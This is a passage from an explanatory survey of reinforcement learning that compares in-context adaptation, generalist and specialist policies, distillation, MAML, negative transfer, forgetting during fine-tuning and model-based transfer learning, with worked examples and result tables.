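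AdA was tested on 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator, with up to 13 attempts at each. On more than 80% of the tasks, its last attempt was better when it had more attempts. With only one attempt, it scored the same as an agent trained solely on single attempts, so learning to use repeated attempts did not harm its zero-shot performance.

People and AdA also attempted 30 hand-designed tasks, and both improved over repeated attempts at similar rates. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in the training tasks. AdA solved others that the people could not, though they reported a delay in the controls that may have lowered their scores.

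A plain recurrent network did not adapt in this world, but adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Training on randomly chosen tasks worked much worse than using a curriculum. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for larger networks. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they provide little evidence of how AdA would perform in a different kind of world.

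### Transformers that learn from their own history

Researchers now call this approach **in-context reinforcement learning**, where "context" means the history that a transformer receives as input, not the scenario parameters. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) characterises it by performance that improves as the history grows while the weights stay fixed.

Such an agent can also learn from recordings. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first episodes to its last. It then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because actions improve over the course of a recording, an accurate prediction is a slightly better action than those in the history. The transformer improved in new tasks without any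 change to its weights, and it needed less data than the original algorithm.

Much of this speed comes from familiarity with the kind of task. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer often went straight to a reward after finding it once. It beat standard Q-learning agents trained on the same experience, and the paper attributes this to what the transformer had learned from other tasks of the same type. The transformer outperformed them even in states missing from its history.

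*XLand-100B* (2024) provides learning histories from nearly 30,000 tasks, totalling 100 billion steps, and reports that common in-context methods struggle on new tasks. An agent called OmniRL trains on a vast set of artificial problems with random transitions and rewards instead of designed tasks, but it works only with discrete states and actions, according to *ICR-RL* (2025). *ICR-RL* skips such training and uses a general-purpose model that predicts numbers from examples.

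*Vintix II* (2026) tested one transformer on 46 unseen tasks in ten domains. Given a few expert demonstrations from each new task, the model exceeded 75% of the expert's performance in four domains: driving (102%), two kinds of building energy control (78% and 92%) and a set of control problems (100%). On five unseen robot-arm tasks, it scored 8.2% higher than REGENT, an earlier method. These scores don't measure zero-shot generalisation, because the model received demonstrations from the test tasks. *Vintix II* also tested the model on the same 46 tasks with an empty history, which is much closer to the zero-shot setting.

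The agent can also be a language model. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains one over repeated episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others such as Mastermind and mazes. This is a much larger change than a new level of a familiar game, because the rules and the best strategies differ.

### Why inference can fail

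The agent has to survive long enough to adapt. Kumar and colleagues point out that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data on rocky ground could wreck a robot whose policy isn't yet suited to that terrain. RMA cuts the time needed to adapt to less than a second, but a mistake can be fatal sooner than that. Their robot had no camera and sometimes failed after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

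Safe actions may also reveal too little. In the earlier example of the reversible control, a push of $u$ moves the system by $cu$, where $c$ is 1 or −1. If random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 affect each movement, an agent that pushes by 0.1 and judges the sign of $c$ from the direction of movement will be wrong about 16% of the time. A push of 0.3 reduces this to about 0.1%, but moves the system three times as far, possibly in the wrong direction. If there is time, nine pushes of 0.1 provide as much evidence as one of 0.3.

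Some parameters can only be identified by taking risks. A driver can't measure the limit of a tyre's grip without coming close to a skid, and the walking robot's code changed only once its feet were slipping on the oil. A policy trained on reward will take such risks only if the information is worth more than the expected loss. That depends on the simulator's penalty for a fall, which may be far smaller than the cost of repairing a real robot.

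The memory is also hard to train. When RL² fell behind the Gittins index with 50 levers, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. RL²'s low scores in the 2018 comparison of algorithms are consistent with this. Supervised training of an estimator avoids some of this difficulty but requires a simulator that reveals the true parameters.

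Finally, an agent can recognise a scenario only in terms of those it trained on. In other scenarios, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder to form wrong beliefs and the policy to be unable to interpret unfamiliar beliefs. The robot's 12-kilogram load and SPARC's results after the physics update show that neither failure is inevitable. In both cases, though, the new scenario probably called for a stronger or modified version of a familiar response. The reversed controls on a cart would call for the opposite response, which an agent that had never trained with them would have no reason to consider. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest checking the decoder's predictions while the agent acts, since large errors could mean that the agent is outside the scenarios it trained on and needs more training.

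## Retraining, fine-tuning and transfer for each new scenario

When a policy can't adapt within an episode, an engineer can train a specialist from scratch or continue training an existing policy. Both approaches can require less training than a generalist, and sometimes they work better.

### Comparing the cost of training

Let $S$ be the number of steps needed to train one specialist, $G$ the number needed to train a generalist, and $F$ the number needed to fine-tune the generalist for one scenario. The table uses illustrative values, in millions of steps, of $S = 3$, $G = 60$ and $F = 0.3$.

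| Approach | Total for $N$ scenarios | $N = 10$ | $N = 20$ | $N = 30$ | $N = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | $N \cdot S$ | 30 | 60 | 90 | 300 |
| Generalist | $G$ | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Generalist, fine-tuned each time | $G + N \cdot F$ | 63 | 66 | 69 | 90 |

Specialists and the generalist need the same total training at $N = G/S = 20$ scenarios. Fine-tuning the generalist for each scenario raises this number to $N = G/(S-F)$, or about 22. The increase is small because fine-tuning is quick. If $F$ were as large as $S$, the fine-tuned generalist would need more total training than specialists for any number of scenarios.

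The sum leaves out the quality of the final policy, which may matter more than the amount of training, and the delay that training causes. A generalist can start work in a new scenario immediately, whereas training on a real machine that takes 20 actions per second would take about 4 hours for 0.3 million steps and 42 hours for 3 million. The machine may also damage itself or its surroundings during training. Training in a simulator avoids both problems, but only if the engineer knows the new scenario well enough to simulate it.

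Every specialist policy and every fine-tuned copy also needs its own safety check, whereas a generalist policy needs a single check that has to cover the whole range of scenarios.

### Why a generalist can fall behind

If training in scenario A would raise a weight by 1 and training in scenario B would lower it by 1, the average update is zero and neither scenario improves. This conflict between updates is called **interference**. For a network with many weights, researchers compare the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

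In *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026) studied tasks that pass through several phases, each with its own dynamics or rewards. They point out that a single policy that observes the current phase can, in principle, reproduce any set of specialist policies, each trained for one phase, so if the specialists do better, the reason must lie in training.

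In the main test, high-altitude platforms had to move to wherever demand for phone coverage was greatest. With phases of 500 steps, the single policy got worse as the number of phases grew, while the specialist policies performed about the same. Larger networks didn't close the gap, and a network with eight layers did worse than one with six.

Loussouarn and colleagues then measured whether the phases were pulling the weights in opposite directions. If $M$ phases produce perpendicular updates of equal size, the cosine between each update and their average is $1/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.71 for two phases and 0.22 for 20. The measured values were 0.68 and 0.20, so the phases were mostly not opposed. Each phase had only a small influence on the shared update, an effect the researchers call gradient dilution. This explains why two methods designed to remove conflicts between updates did not help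 much.

Conflict between tasks may matter more in other settings. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports less conflict in a mixture of experts than in a single network. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to some of several small networks, called experts. The reduction was greatest when the router sent different tasks to different experts.

A weakness of specialists is that they divide the training data. On a pendulum with ten identical phases and 5 million steps in total, each specialist received only 500,000 steps and did far worse than the shared policy. The specialists needed at least 10 million steps in total to come close. When the phases had different target angles, the shared policy still did better if the differences were small, but did worse once they reached half their maximum.

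Unlike scenario parameters, which stay fixed within an episode, these phases follow one another, so one specialist may leave the next in a bad position. In a small grid world, separately trained specialists took an immediate reward in 90% of episodes and got trapped behind a wall for the next phase.

### Using specialists to teach a generalist

**Distillation** trains one network to reproduce the behaviour of others, so an engineer can train specialists and still end up with a single policy. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) combined distillation with further reinforcement learning in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*.

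The simplest example is a corridor that leads to five branches, with an input that indicates which branch contains the goal. A generalist quickly learned to move along the corridor but then always went to the middle branch, because the input had been irrelevant in the corridor and the network had learned to ignore it. A specialist with only one possible goal doesn't need the input and can quickly learn the route. The method has four steps.

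1. Train a generalist on all levels until its score stops rising.
2. Copy it to make a group of specialists, and train each copy on a few of the levels where the generalist does worst.
3. Record successful episodes from the specialists, and from the generalist on the other levels.
4. Resume training the generalist on all levels, with an added incentive to choose the recorded actions.

On Procgen, Jia and colleagues used 1,024 training levels and 75 specialists with four levels each. They counted the specialists' experience toward the total budget. The table shows average scores on 1,000 unseen levels for four of the seven games they tested.

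| Game | PPO generalist | Generalist taught by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 24.3 | 30.0 |
| Chaser | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| FruitBot | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| StarPilot | 38.0 | 48.7 |

Scores rose on all seven games, though these were the games where PPO had the most room for improvement. The gains were smaller with a stronger learning algorithm, whose score on BigFish went from 28.0 to 30.9.

When the generalist only imitated the specialists' recorded actions, it scored 22.1 on unseen BigFish levels, below ordinary PPO. Jia and colleagues suggest that the specialists had learned different responses to similar situations, so their recordings conflicted.

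A model that imitated its teachers perfectly would still only match them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) shows this limit in language models, using a separate specialist for each of four kinds of reasoning task. Ordinary distillation quickly brought a single model up to the specialists' average, but the model then stopped improving. The paper's alternative trains the model on its own rewards, but strengthens the part of each update that matches the direction of the specialist's learning. This model beat the relevant specialist on all four tasks.

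### How MAML prepares a policy for fine-tuning

A generalist is trained to perform well without further updates, which doesn't necessarily make it a good starting point for fine-tuning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced MAML, optimises the score *after* an update. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss in scenario $i$ with weights $\theta$. The inner update adapts the weights to one scenario:

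$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta).$$

The outer update then changes the shared starting weights to lower the loss of the adapted ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the two updates. For example, suppose a policy has one weight, $\theta$, and two scenarios, A and B, with losses $L_A = \theta^2$ and $L_B = 4(\theta - 10)^2$. The ideal weight is 0 in A and 10 in B. Ordinary training on both minimises the sum of the losses, which gives $\theta = 8$.

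With $\alpha = 0.1$, one inner update from 8 gives 6.4 in scenario A and 9.6 in scenario B. The adapted policy does well in B but is still far from the ideal weight in A. For any starting weight, the inner update leaves 80% of the distance to the ideal in A, but only 20% in B. The total loss after adaptation is therefore

$$(0.8\,\theta)^2 + 4\big(0.2\,(\theta - 10)\big)^2 = 0.64\,\theta^2 + 0.16\,(\theta - 10)^2,$$

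which is lowest at $\theta = 2$. Starting from 8, an outer update with $\beta = 0.1$ moves the weight to 7.04, and further updates take it towards 2.

| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 (MAML) | 260 | 12.8 |

MAML starts close to A, where learning is slow, because a single update can cover most of the distance to B. Its policy can be much worse before it adapts, which matters if it has to act safely from the first step.

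The outer update takes a lot of computation because differentiating through the inner update requires second derivatives. Omitting them made little difference in the paper's image-classification tests and made the network's computation about a third faster. In the example above, this shortcut would settle at 5 instead of 2, with a loss of 20 after one update.

The paper's reinforcement-learning tests of MAML included simulated running robots that had to adapt to a new speed or direction. Each update usually used 4,000 steps (20 episodes of 200). Policies trained with MAML performed well after two or three updates and adapted much faster than policies that started from random weights or ordinary pretraining. Ordinary pretraining was sometimes worse than random weights.

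### Meta-learning compared with ordinary pretraining

Later tests were less favourable to meta-learning. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared it with training one policy on many tasks and then fine-tuning it. They tested Reptile, a gradient-based method related to MAML but simpler; RL², which is memory-based; and PEARL, which infers a description of the task from recent experience.

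On CoinRun, each method trained on up to 10,000 levels for 100 million steps, then had 2 million steps on each of 20 unseen levels. Ordinary pretraining plus fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest score. Reptile improved but remained behind, and RL² didn't improve.

In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained on ten tasks and then had to learn an eleventh, with rewards only for success. Fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or training from scratch. On Atari, agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps to learn a new one. Training from scratch was competitive with every form of pretraining, probably because the games have little in common.

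Mandi and colleagues distinguish new tasks from *variations* of one task, such as a change in friction, and argue that meta-learning had mostly succeeded on variations. Most scenario parameters that concern an engineer are variations, so the CoinRun results are more relevant than those for Atari and the robot arm. A single observation was also enough to identify each task in the study. That puts RL² and PEARL at a disadvantage, because they work by inferring hidden differences between tasks.

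*Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why simple pretraining can outperform meta-learning. It compares MAML with ordinary training on randomly drawn tasks. MAML's objective is closer to what the engineer wants but harder to optimise, and with little data that difficulty can cancel out the advantage.

### When earlier training gets in the way

**Negative transfer** occurs when a policy's old weights are a worse starting point than random ones. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reports a severe case with a simulated robot arm. Trained from scratch, the arm learned to push an object around a wall almost perfectly within 3 million steps. When it had learned a sweeping task first, it failed completely at the pushing task after the same amount of training. This happened with both PPO and SAC, another common algorithm.

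The relation between the old and new tasks seems to matter. A gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new doesn't seem to explain the problem, because the same network then did much better on a third task, closing a window, and four remedies for such a loss didn't solve the problem.

Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks. Negative transfer was common, and usually worse with PPO than with SAC. It also depended on the order of the tasks. With SAC, learning a pushing task first did little harm to learning the next task, but pushing tasks were hard to learn after other tasks.

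Their remedy is to reset the network before each new task, train it from scratch, and distil the result into a second network that also keeps the earlier skills. This avoids negative transfer by giving up the head start from earlier training, so each new task again needs about as much training as a specialist policy. These tasks require quite different movements. A smaller change, such as a slightly longer pole, would presumably cause less negative transfer.

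### Forgetting useful skills during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a policy lose skills that the new scenario still requires. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can already pick up and place objects, but now has to open a drawer to reach them. While it learns to open the drawer, it gets no practice with the objects, and the updates change weights that both skills share. By the time it can open the drawer, it has forgotten how to pick up and place the objects.

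Supervised learning largely avoids this because the training data cover the whole task from the beginning, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent's current skill determines what it practises.

One solution is to store situations from the earlier training and penalise the policy for changing its behaviour in them. If $\pi_*$ is the original policy, $\pi_\theta$ the one in training and $B$ the set of stored states, the penalty is

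$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right].$$

Wołczyk and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row, starting from a policy that could already do the last two. With the penalty, the arm completed all four in 80% of attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch, so it gained almost nothing from the policy's existing skills.

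They also fine-tuned a policy for NetHack, a game set in randomly generated dungeons. The original policy imitated a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, but adding a similar penalty raised the score to over 10,000. This penalty applied to the states the policy was currently visiting. That version failed on the robot tasks, where it also preserved the original policy's useless behaviour in the first two stages.

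### Training on a few scenarios and reusing the policies

An engineer can train more than one policy but fewer than one per scenario. **Model-based transfer learning**, from Cho, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, trains specialists for a few well-chosen scenarios. In each remaining scenario, it uses the specialist that performs best there, without changing its weights. With the illustrative figures above, training 15 specialists would take 45 million steps, whether they served 20 scenarios or 100.

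To choose where to train, the method needs to predict how well a policy will work elsewhere. It assumes that performance falls in a straight line with distance. If a policy trained at parameter value $x$ scores $J(x)$ there, its predicted score at $x'$ is

$$\hat{J}(x, x') = J(x) - k\,|x - x'|,$$

where $k$ is the loss per unit of distance. Suppose the scenarios are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, a policy trained at 5 scores 0.9, and $k = 0.1$. Its predicted score at 10 is 0.4. A second policy trained at 8, if it also scored 0.9 there, would raise the best predicted scores at 7, 8, 9 and 10 by a total of 1.0. Training it at 6 instead would add only 0.5.

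The score $J(x)$ is unknown until a policy is trained at $x$, so the method estimates it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty from nearby results. The method then picks the scenario with the largest expected total improvement, adding a bonus for uncertainty so that it also tries unfamiliar regions.

Cho and colleagues tested this on ten traffic problems and twelve control problems, each with one varying parameter and 40 to 100 scenarios. Scores run from 0 to 1. The generalist received the parameter as an input. The last row shows the score that the same step-by-step selection could achieve if every result were known in advance.

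| Method | Policies trained | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for every scenario | 40–100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| Generalist | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| Scenarios chosen at random | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| Model-based transfer learning | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Selection with full information | – | 0.785 | 0.930 |

In the best cases, model-based transfer learning matched both the specialists and the generalist with 30 times fewer samples on traffic problems and 43 times fewer on control problems.

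Reusing 15 policies can beat training a specialist for every scenario, because training runs sometimes fail and a good policy from a neighbouring scenario can then do better than the local specialist. On a simulated running robot with varying friction, the specialists averaged 0.669 and the reused policies 0.940. Because of such failures, a specialist's score can also be well below the best achievable return, so studies that use it to calculate regret may underestimate regret.

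Most of the benefit came from having several policies to choose from, since 15 random scenarios did nearly as well as 15 carefully chosen ones. Picking the best policy for each scenario requires trying them all in that scenario or reliably predicting which will do best. Trying them is easy in a simulator, but it uses data from the test scenario, so the result isn't strictly zero-shot generalisation.

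### Detecting the pattern before choosing scenarios

The straight-line assumption treats all scenarios as equally difficult, and the original method handles only one varying parameter. Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to three. They split the score of a policy trained in scenario $x$ and used in scenario $y$ into four parts:

$$J(\pi_x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y) + C.$$

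Here $f$ is the quality of the policy, $g$ reflects the difficulty of the new scenario, $h$ is the effect of the difference between the two scenarios, and $C$ is a constant. In some problems, $f$ hardly varies and $h$ falls steadily with distance in every direction. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern "Mountain" because performance peaks at the training scenario and slopes down from there.

If a problem has this pattern, the engineer doesn't need to predict which scenarios will produce good policies. They only need to spread the training scenarios so that every other scenario is close to one of them, which is a clustering problem. After training each policy, the method checks whether the policies vary little in quality and whether, for most parameters, performance drops as the value moves in either direction from the training scenario. If both are true, it chooses the next scenario by clustering.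 Otherwise, it uses the Gaussian process.

| Task | Scenarios | Policies reused | Specialists | Generalist | Random choice | Gaussian process | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 12 | 0.935 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Two-legged walker | 512 | 12 | 0.779 | 0.568 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Driving at junctions | 216 | 50 | 0.205 | 0.379 | 0.529 | 0.584 | 0.568 |
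| Crop management | 216 | 50 | 0.213 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.220 |

Detection raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.29 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and selection with full information scores 1. The differences in the raw scores are small, and detection was not the best method on every task. Its advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to commit to one selection method without knowing which suits the problem.

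The generalist came first on the pole task here, with 0.997, so generalists are not always inferior. In the 2024 study, generalists scored only 0.54 to 0.72 when one property of the cart or pole varied, but that study used a different learning algorithm and a much wider range, from a tenth to ten times the standard value.

*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from one pretrained generalist policy and fine-tunes several copies, each on a different group of scenarios. Performance improves quickly on some groups but stalls or declines on others, so dividing the training equally wastes some of it. The method fits a curve to each copy's progress in each scenario, and uses these curves to divide the remaining training budget so that as many scenarios as possible have at least one adequate policy. It updates the curves and the division as new results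 arrive. In tests that included control tasks and language models, the method was up to about twice as sample-efficient as continuing to train a single policy on everything.
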